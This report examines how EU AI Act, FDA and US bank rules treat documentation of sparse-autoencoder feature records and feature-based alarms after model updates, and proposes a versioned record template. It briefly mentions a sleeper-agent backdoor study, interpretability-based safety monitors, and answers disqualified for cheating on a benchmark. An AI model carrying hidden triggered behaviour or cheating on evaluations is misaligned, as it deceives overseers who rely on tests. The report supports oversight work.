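Developers have a practical reason to recheck labels and alarms after an update, but none of the EU and US rules covered here requires them to document a model's internal features. The rules mostly require a description of the system, an account of what changed, and evidence that the new version still works. Feature records, which document individual labelled features, could add to that evidence.

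| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What an update can require |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | New documentation and sometimes a new assessment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | New documentation |
| US medical devices | In force | Tests under an approved plan, or a new submission |
| US bank models | Non-binding guidance that excludes generative AI | Further validation, depending on the change |

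### Documentation for high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's most demanding documentation rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. In the European Commission's online text, Article 11 requires the provider (usually the developer) to write technical documentation before releasing such a system and to keep that documentation up to date. It must be detailed enough for authorities to judge whether the system complies. Small and mid-sized companies can use a simplified form.

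Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Several items concern updates directly: the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, changes the provider has planned in advance, relevant changes made over the system's lifetime, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also describe the system's "general logic", the main design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters". It must also assess the technical measures that help deployers (the organisations that use the system) interpret the system's outputs.

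Annex IV doesn't mention activations, features or dictionaries. A provider could include feature records under "general logic", but a clear account of the system's inputs, design and purpose would probably be enough. Records of features used in an alarm fit more naturally under human oversight, where the provider has to describe the measures that let people supervise the system.

The Act comes closest to internal features in its rules for outside assessors (notified bodies). Under Annex VII, a notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters if it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking compliance. It could then run an SAE on the model, though nothing requires it to. Article 43 lets providers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance without a notified body. In those cases, an outsider might never check a feature record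 unless an authority asked for the documentation.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product law, such as medical devices. If the invented medical chatbot counts as a high-risk medical device, its provider has until the later date. The duties could also be lighter by then, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 which ones, possibly including documentation, it will limit for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

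An update can also bring an older system under these rules. A high-risk system released before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and then all the duties apply, including the assessment. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if they never change. A provider planning to update an older system has good reason to prepare the documentation in advance, since it will have to cover the whole system.

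### When does an update require a new assessment?

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider has to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The provider has to repeat this process, called conformity assessment, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either changes the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

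Applied to the invented chatbot, assuming it is high-risk, the definition would probably work like this:

| Update | Probably a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Quantization that the original assessment planned for | No |
| Unplanned fine-tuning that leaves accuracy, safety and oversight within the requirements | No |
| Unplanned fine-tuning that disables an alarm needed for human oversight | Yes |
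| Extending the chatbot from general information to recommending treatments | Yes, unless the original assessment covered it |

Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says that a change of software architecture, for example, may require a new assessment. The recital covers changes that "may affect" compliance, which is a looser test than the definition's, which covers changes that do affect it. Providers can't be sure how strictly authorities will apply the definition.

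Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release. Recital 128 describes this learning as the system automatically adapting how it works, so the exception doesn't clearly cover a developer who fine-tunes a model and ships a new version. But the Act's definition of "substantial modification" already excludes changes planned in the original assessment, so the developer may not need the exception.

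*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers a common case. A vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. CERRE concludes that this may or may not be a substantial modification, depending on what the provider anticipated in the first assessment. A provider can therefore either assess a wide range of possible updates at the start or reassess more often later. When CERRE published the paper in June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

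The legal test is not how much a model changes internally. Fine-tuning can replace many active features without affecting compliance. A much smaller change could matter more if it disrupted an alarm, as brief safety training did in Shire and Kim's experiments. If a provider relied on such an alarm for human oversight, the alarm's failure could affect compliance even if the chatbot's answers hardly changed.

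Assessing each system separately can also miss a problem. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its warnings. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan approved in advance. The update makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the second system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on, so its warnings may get worse. A frozen SAE or probe has the same weakness because it depends on a model that someone else may update.

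### Fine-tuners and general-purpose models

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system becomes its provider. So does a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by building a recruitment tool on a general chatbot. The Digital Omnibus specifies that the original provider must share enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

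A company that uses a model through an online interface usually receives only text, not activations, so it can't recheck feature labels after an update. The provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on the technical access needed for compliance. But compliance doesn't require feature records, so the supplier could reasonably argue that the agreement needn't include activations. The provider might then have to negotiate for that access or ask the supplier to maintain the records.

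The Act's separate documentation duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep the documentation current and make it available to the AI Office on request. Annex XI, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act, requires the documentation to cover the model's intended tasks, architecture, training methods, data, computing power and energy use, among other items. Providers of the most capable models must also describe their evaluations and adversarial testing. Like Annex IV, Annex XI doesn't mention internal features.

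Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model remains the same model through everything its provider does after the main pretraining run, including fine-tuning, so the provider updates the existing documentation. A replacement trained from scratch is a new model and needs its own documentation. The line between these two cases falls roughly where a developer can no longer run the old SAE directly.

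The guidelines also explain when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider too. The main test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, so if training took $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the threshold is $10^{24}$. Most fine-tuning uses far less. A company above the threshold has to document only its modification.

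Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether feature labels or alarm thresholds need rechecking. The safety training that disrupted Shire and Kim's probe would fall far below the computing threshold. A company that did such training could still be the provider of a high-risk system, because that depends on how it uses or modifies the system, not on how much computing power it uses.

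### Medical devices and banks in the United States

US law lets a medical device maker get future updates approved in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

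FDA guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The changes should be specific enough to test. For example, the medical chatbot's developer might plan to retrain it each year on new drug information and release the new version only if it passes a fixed set of accuracy and safety tests. A plan to switch to whichever model is best at the time would probably be too vague.

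The FDA guidance concentrates on data, retraining, performance and how the maker releases the update. It doesn't require internal features, but a developer could include them in the tests. If the chatbot has an alarm based on the "medication dosages" feature, the plan could set a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate. An update that failed either test would need a fix before release. This is a good use for a feature record because the tests can measure whether the alarm works even if the feature doesn't fully explain the chatbot's behaviour.

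The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other US agencies, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The full *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

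The guidance recommends validating a model (testing whether it is reliable and fit for its purpose) before first use and monitoring it afterwards. How often a bank validates it again should depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so the guidance does not currently specify what a bank should revalidate when it updates a chatbot. Banks still have to decide for themselves how to control these systems. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

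Validators usually check whether a model's design makes sense, for example by examining the economic theory behind it. Where that isn't practical, SR 26-2 suggests alternatives such as "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. This is the most direct official support for interpretability among the rules discussed here, but the guidance is non-binding and excludes the chatbots and agents for which researchers have built most labelled dictionaries. A language model that only classifies documents might still be covered as non-generative AI, and a bank could train an SAE on it.

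### Explaining a decision and describing a system

Technical documentation describes how a system works in general, but a person refused a job may want to know why the system ranked them poorly. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer has to provide the explanation, although it may know far less about the model than the developer does.

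Much of this explanation needn't involve the model's internals. An employer could say that the system ranked an applicant 40th out of 200, that recruiters read only the top 20 applications, and that the applicant lacked a required licence. But it would need evidence that the missing licence affected the ranking, which it could get by submitting the same application with the licence added and checking whether the rank improved.

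A feature record can't establish this on its own. Suppose a feature labelled "gaps in employment" was active on the application. The record shows what usually activates the feature, but the feature might not have affected the ranking in this case. The developer would have to run the application with the feature on and again with it off, using the SAE's reconstruction both times, and compare the rankings. The developer should also change the employment dates in the text, because the label could be wrong.

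Updates make these explanations harder to provide. If a system rejects an applicant in February and the developer replaces its model in March, an explanation given in April has to describe the February model, because the new one could rank the same application differently and for different reasons. A developer who wants to use features for such explanations therefore has to keep the old model and its SAE, while the general documentation has to describe the current model.

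This right under Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Since Article 86 covers decisions made with high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Would two analysts submit the same explanation?

An internal explanation is useful to a regulator only if it doesn't depend heavily on who did the analysis. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Mahale didn't change the model during the test.

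Finding a circuit involves many choices, such as how to disable a connection, how to measure the effect and how many connections to keep. Mahale took options for seven of these choices from published software and ran 15,840 combinations. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement that a provider might include in its Annex IV documentation. Each statement gave the circuit's size (small, medium or large) and whether most of it lay in the model's early, middle or late layers. About half the combinations produced no circuit under Mahale's rules, which left 7,561 statements.

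Mahale then calculated the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that gave statement $c$. If six of ten analyses gave one statement and four gave another, the probability would be $1 - (30 + 12)/90$, or about 53%. In Mahale's results it was 73.2%. The most common statement, a large circuit mostly in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of analyses. The next, a small circuit mostly in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same unchanged model.

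Part of the disagreement comes from including the circuit's size in the statement. An analyst who keeps 10,000 connections will naturally describe a larger circuit than one who keeps 10. The table shows how much disagreement remained when Mahale removed some of the differences:

| Change to the comparison | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Compare only analyses that measure effects the same way | 59.4% |
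| Leave size out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Leave size out and compare only circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

The last figure is the fairest measure of disagreement about where the behaviour is located, and it is still high for an official document. It averages over circuits of very different sizes. Among pairs of equal size, 34–58% disagreed when the circuits had 10 to 2,000 connections, and none disagreed at 5,000 or more.

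The agreement between large circuits means little, because random sets of 1,000 or more connections also always produced the same statement. A circuit that includes some of nearly everything will look much the same however an analyst chooses it. Across all sizes, though, pairs of real circuits disagreed less often than pairs of random ones of equal size (27% compared with 42%), so the method finds some real structure.

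The circuits differed in mechanism, not just in description. Two circuits typically shared only 4% of their connections. When Mahale checked which sentences each circuit completed correctly, the circuits agreed barely more often than chance would predict given their overall accuracy.

These percentages may not match the disagreement between real analysts. Mahale gave every surviving combination equal weight, whereas specialists might mostly use a few standard settings. One way of measuring effects was used in 52% of the surviving analyses but only a quarter of the planned ones. The study also covers a single task and a small model from 2019. Mahale planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M.

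Mahale proposes that a provider should submit an explanation only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses support it. With a tolerance of $\alpha$, at least $1 - \alpha$ of the analyses must support the most common explanation. Even with a tolerance of 20%, GPT-2's circuits fell far short of the required 80%. A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which analysis is right, but the provider would have to list the reasonable analyses honestly.

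### Applying the test to feature records

The claim in a feature record is narrower than the claim in a circuit. Two analysts who use the same model, SAE and texts will measure almost exactly the same feature strengths, but if each trains a new SAE, differences between seeds could easily lead them to document different features. A provider who submits feature records therefore has to preserve the exact SAE and give assessors access to it.

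Analysts could still disagree about whether a label fits. Suppose the chatbot's developer tests the label "medication dosages" after an update, using three judge models, four sets of texts and two reasonable pass marks, which gives 24 analyses. If the label passes in 21 of them (87.5%), it meets Mahale's standard at a tolerance of 20% but not at 10%. The developer should run the same analyses on the old model, because if the label also passed only 21 times before the update, the result gives no evidence of a change.

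But agreement doesn't make a label correct. If every set of texts is in English, all 24 analyses could miss that the feature fails in Serbian, which testing the label in each language the patients use would reveal. A very broad label, such as "words in sentences", might pass every time and give an assessor no information. Testing the label on random features would reveal that problem.

### How much weight should regulators give to internal evidence?

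The best argument for internal evidence is that tests of a model's outputs can't cover every situation, so a model may pass them all and still have a harmful behaviour that only an unusual prompt triggers. In the "sleeper agent" comparison, a crosscoder found features linked to the hidden behaviour. A list of changed features could therefore help a developer choose new tests after an update, even if many of its labels were wrong. The developer would document the test results as the main evidence and cite the features as the reason for choosing those tests.

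Financial validators could use features in a similar way. Suppose a feature of a bank's loan-document classifier seems to respond to the names of poor neighbourhoods. A validator could change only the address in a set of applications and see whether the classifier's scores change. A change would be direct evidence of a problem, even if the feature's label was inaccurate. Tatsat and Shater's Barclays paper is also cautious about labels.

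Features are also useful in alarms, because developers can measure an alarm's errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides compliance checks into controls, such as documentation and oversight procedures, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Under this division, a feature record by itself is only a control, because it shows that the developer wrote down what the feature is supposed to detect. To show that the alarm still works after an update, the developer has to test it on the new version.

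The evidence is much weaker for using features to describe a model's "general logic". A dictionary is incomplete and labels often predict poorly how features affect output, so even a list of accurately labelled features could mislead readers about how the model reaches its answers. Regulators who required such lists might get a lot of paperwork that assessors couldn't easily check.

Anthropic's own use of interpretability supports giving it a secondary role. In a December 2026 account of the interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey reports that a complete explanation of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text have been more successful, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. These tools differ from labelled SAE features, so this isn't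 a direct judgement on feature records. Still, Anthropic has full access to its models and unusual expertise in interpreting them. If its researchers don't rely on their best tools as a main safeguard, a regulator has little reason to accept internal evidence in place of ordinary safety tests.

Providers who include feature records voluntarily may also have to keep them current, because Article 11 requires up-to-date technical documentation and makes no exception for optional material. A provider who submits 10,000 labels may have to recheck or withdraw them after each update. The Act also allows fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information when they request it, so submitting an outdated label could be riskier than submitting none. A provider would be safer submitting records only for the features it relies on, such as those used in alarms, and stating which version of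 the model each test used.

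## What should a feature record contain, and when should it be rechecked?

After an update, a test result is only useful if readers can tell which version of the model it describes. Many model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, don't make this clear. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found that developers often change a model without updating its documentation, and version information is inconsistent or missing. Over 80% of the cards didn't cover interpretability. Their proposed scoring scheme gives 3 points out of 100 for a model's version and version history, and has no item for interpretability.

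In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter model card template for models whose weights anyone can download. Safety results apply "only to this specific release and checkpoint". Anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card, and should mark which sections are still valid. The card also has its own version number, the date of its last update and a date for its next review. The same rules would suit records of internal features, although the template has no field for them.

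A feature record should also include dated corrections, because a published result can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic lowered one web-browsing score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.72% to 74.01%, and the changelog explains that a better method of detecting cheating had disqualified nine more answers. Anthropic also removed a quotation from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after releasing the model, because the quotation had come from Claude Opus 4.6.

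### What happens to published labels

Public feature browsers tie each label to one model and one SAE. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* defines a feature's identifier as its model, SAE and index. The SAE's name normally includes the layer and an author, as in GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, the example in Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes feature 6159 as a Chinese-language feature, which the Qwen team suppressed to stop a model from mixing Chinese into an English answer. To find this feature, a reader also needs the SAE's name, because the release includes 224 SAEs for Qwen3 models alone, each with its own feature 6159.

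When a developer releases a new model, the old model's feature labels usually aren't carried over to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for Gemma 2, which Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offers for research on that model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides newly trained SAEs for Gemma 3, and Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides another set for Gemma 4. Neuronpedia's identifiers don't include a link between a feature and its counterpart in an earlier model, so an auditor can't use them to follow "medication dosages" from one generation to the next.

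Features can be easier to track from a base model to its chat version. McDougall and colleagues started each chat model's SAE from the base model's SAE and fine-tuned it, so features with the same index may well have the same meaning. A developer could test the base model's label on the chat feature before writing a new one. This isn't possible if the chat model's SAE comes from a separate project. For example, Qwen-Scope mostly covers base models, so *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced new SAEs, trained on different text, for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.

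Labels also change while the model stays the same. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced new labels for many Gemma 2 features, written with a newer labelling method. Old and new labels can lead to different predictions about when a feature activates. For one GPT-2 feature, Neuronpedia lists a label about reasons given for events and another about the word "explanation". Testing the feature on a sentence that gives a reason without using that word would help show which label is right. Some labels are faulty. One Neuronpedia label for a Gemma 3 feature is a long passage of the labelling model's working notes, which a length limit would have caught.

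### A proposed record

The record below is a proposal based on the evidence in earlier sections, not an existing standard. It describes the dosage feature of the invented medical chatbot, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chatbot 1.0, with a hash of its weights | Different versions can share a name |
| SAE | Name, file hash and any rescaling of activations | The index is meaningless without the exact SAE |
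| Location | Output of layer 20, index 4,127 | Identifies the feature within the model and SAE |
| Decoder direction | A copy of the vector | Needed for steering and for comparing dictionaries |
| Label and author | "Medication dosages", with the labelling model and prompt version | A new labelling method can change the wording |
| Test texts | 800 texts, with the feature's strength on each | Shows whether the same inputs still activate the feature |
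| Label score | 0.88 on 400 of the texts | Gives later scores a baseline |
| Stability | Found in 4 of 5 SAEs trained with other seeds | Helps to interpret its absence from a new dictionary |
| Effect | 40% of answers contain doses when the feature is strengthened, 11% with random directions | The label is weak evidence about output |
| Threshold | 5.0, with 1.0% false alarms and 82% of dosage messages detected | Needed only if an alarm uses the feature |
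| Last check | 1 December 2026, on version 1.0 | Shows which results are older than an update |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the code. Names are a less reliable way to identify a model. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page describes its SAEs as trained on the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3, but an example further down gives the 270-million-parameter base model. A developer would soon notice that mix-up because the two models' activations have different lengths, but confusing the base and chat versions of a single model would cause no error message. Even the right name may not identify the exact version. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, Anthropic trained its SAE for Claude Mythos Preview on a post-training snapshot, which may differ slightly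 from the released model.

The SAE entry needs to include any rescaling because even the correct SAE file can give wrong feature strengths if someone prepares the activations differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes centring and rescaling activations before applying OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, a step that Gemma Scope's SAEs don't need. It also notes that Qwen-Scope filters out unusually large activations but doesn't give the exact cutoff.

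Of the 800 test texts, the developer keeps 400 for finding a matching feature in a new dictionary and 400 for testing the label. Half the texts in each set mention doses, in every language that patients use. The other half should include similar texts, such as recipes and farming quantities. A score of 0.88 has a margin of error of about 0.03 with 400 texts, but about 0.10 with 40, which is too wide to detect most changes. The threshold needs a separate set of 5,000 ordinary messages because false alarms are rare.

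Measuring stability usually requires training extra SAEs, but McDougall and colleagues released versions of some Gemma 3 dictionaries trained with additional seeds. Developers who use those models can compare the released versions without training any themselves.

The effect entry should state what the researcher intervened on. In Tatsat and Shater's *Beyond the Black Box*, a probe reads SAE features to predict whether an AI agent needs a tool. Removing the ten most important features from the probe's input reversed 4 of 10 predictions for GPT-OSS 20B. This shows that the probe relies on those features. As Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, it doesn't show that the features cause the agent to use a tool, because the intervention didn't change the agent's own activations.

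Mamirov and colleagues recommend publishing documentation in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. If feature records were in JSON, a script could mark every test result as out of date as soon as the model's hash changed.

### One record through three updates

Suppose the developer sets these rules before the first update:

- Retire the label if its score falls below 0.80.
- Retire the claim about the feature's effect if strengthening the feature works about as well as using random directions.
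- Reset the threshold if the false-alarm rate doubles or halves, and retire the alarm if it then detects less than 70% of dosage messages.

These limits are choices, and a different use could justify stricter ones. Setting them in advance stops the developer from lowering the standard to save a label. The table shows the invented results:

| Field | 1.0, original | 1.1, quantized | 2.0, fine-tuned | 3.0, trained from scratch |
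|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and index | SAE A, 4,127 | Carried over | Carried over | SAE B, 88,310 |
| Stability | 4 of 5 seeds | Carried over from 1.0 | Carried over from 1.0 | Needs a new test |
| Score of the old label | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78, label retired |
| Answers with doses, feature strengthened | 40% | 39% | 3%, claim retired | Needs a new test |
| Answers with doses, random directions | 11% | 11% | 2% | Needs a new test |
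| False alarms at the previous threshold | 1.0% | 1.2% | 6.0% | No previous threshold |
| Threshold after the check | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 | Needs a new one |
| Dosage messages detected | 82% | 82% | 76% | Needs a new test |

**Quantization.** Quantizing the model changes its hash, but the SAE, index, decoder direction, label and test texts carry over. The developer runs the stored texts through version 1.1 and repeats the label, threshold and steering tests. The label score falls by 0.01, or four texts out of 400, and no test result reaches its limit. Duan's probes also survived quantization well, but they weren't SAE features, so the developer still has reason to test.

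The developer fine-tunes version 2.0 to stop giving dosage advice. The developer should first check how well SAE A still reconstructs the model's activations. If it does much worse, every record that depends on SAE A is in doubt, and the developer should treat the model as a replacement. In this example, the SAE still works.

The stored texts aren't enough to test the label this time, because the developer chose them using the old model and they could miss new triggers such as "20 kg per hectare". The test should also include a fresh sample of texts that activate the feature in version 2.0. With these texts included, the label scores 0.84, so the developer keeps it.

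False alarms have risen to 6.0%, so the developer raises the threshold to 7.4, which brings them back to 1.0%. The alarm now detects 76% of dosage messages, which is still acceptable. Strengthening the feature no longer makes the chatbot give doses, so the developer removes the claim that it does from the record. The label stays because the feature still detects talk of dosages. The developer also needs a crosscoder or a similar method to look for features that fine-tuning created.

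**A replacement trained from scratch.** SAE A doesn't fit version 3.0, so only the test texts, the limits and the old label carry over, and the label is now a hypothesis. The developer could attach the model to a shared dictionary, but in this example trains a new SAE. Feature 88,310 correlates best with the old feature on the 400 matching texts, and the developer tests the old label on the other 400:

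| Test texts | Number | Feature 88,310 active | Old label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet doses | 120 | 114 | 114 |
| Injection doses | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| Other subjects | 200 | 4 | 196 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | 312 |

A judge who follows the old label predicts that the feature will be active on all 200 dosage texts and none of the others. This is correct for 312 of the 400 texts, a score of 0.78, so the developer retires the label. The errors show that the label failed because the new feature almost never responds to injections. The label "tablet doses" would score 0.97 on the same texts, but the developer thought of it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new texts.

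The developer then looks for a second feature that responds to injections. If one exists, an alarm could use both features, with new thresholds. The old record stays in the archive with links to its successors, because someone may later ask about a decision that version 1.0 or 2.0 made.

### Other reasons to recheck

Some changes require a recheck even when the model's weights stay the same. If the developer rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions, the activations on every later token can change, so the threshold needs a new test. If the hospital starts serving patients in another language, the label needs a new test too. A rewritten label needs a new score, but the steering results remain valid. A scheduled review, as in Chae and colleagues' template, would catch gradual changes in what patients write. A legal duty to update documentation may also require a recheck.

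A developer who doesn't have time to recheck every record should start with features used in alarms, then check those whose strengths on the stored texts changed most. The SAE's encoder computes all the strengths together, so the developer can measure these changes for every feature at once.

### What the procedure costs

Routine checks take little computation or money. If the 5,800 stored texts average 200 tokens, the developer processes about 1.2 million tokens after each update. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes roughly $2 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, or a few minutes on a modern GPU. To score one label on 400 texts, a judge model processes about 80,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that costs 8 cents per label for each judge, or $12 for 50 labels and three judges. Steering tests take longer because the chatbot has to generate answers.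 Writing new labels costs less than scoring them, at about $200 per million features in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline.

The larger costs are training SAEs and paying people to write difficult test texts and check them in each language. McDougall and colleagues call full sets of SAEs costly compared with probes. A developer who needs only one layer can avoid most of that expense, but measuring stability still takes several SAEs. Writing and checking the texts is worthwhile for a few dozen features used in alarms, but hard to justify for every feature in a large dictionary.

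### What a deployer can't check

Suppose a hospital uses the chatbot through an interface (API) that returns only text. The hospital can record the version name, the date and the label the developer supplied, and it can write test texts. It can't calculate the hashes, read the feature's strengths, score the label, strengthen the feature or set its threshold. The version name is useful only if the developer changes it with every update.

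Some APIs do return activations. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says that users can test features on its hosted models without their own GPU. The site supports only some models and SAEs, and it didn't support live tests for Chanin's Gemma 4 SAEs. Tests on a hosted model also wouldn't help a hospital whose chatbot is a private fine-tune of that model, since the results would describe the original.

The developer of a closed model could fill in the missing fields itself. Anthropic, for example, used SAE features when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A hospital could send its test texts to the developer and ask how strongly the feature activates on each one, before and after every update. The developer wouldn't have to share the weights, but the hospital would have to trust the results.

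The hospital can still test the chatbot's behaviour directly by asking the same dosage questions after each update and comparing the answers. If the developer's alarm sends a visible warning, the hospital can also count missed messages and false alarms. These tests could show that the alarm had stopped working, but not whether the feature, the label or the threshold was at fault.
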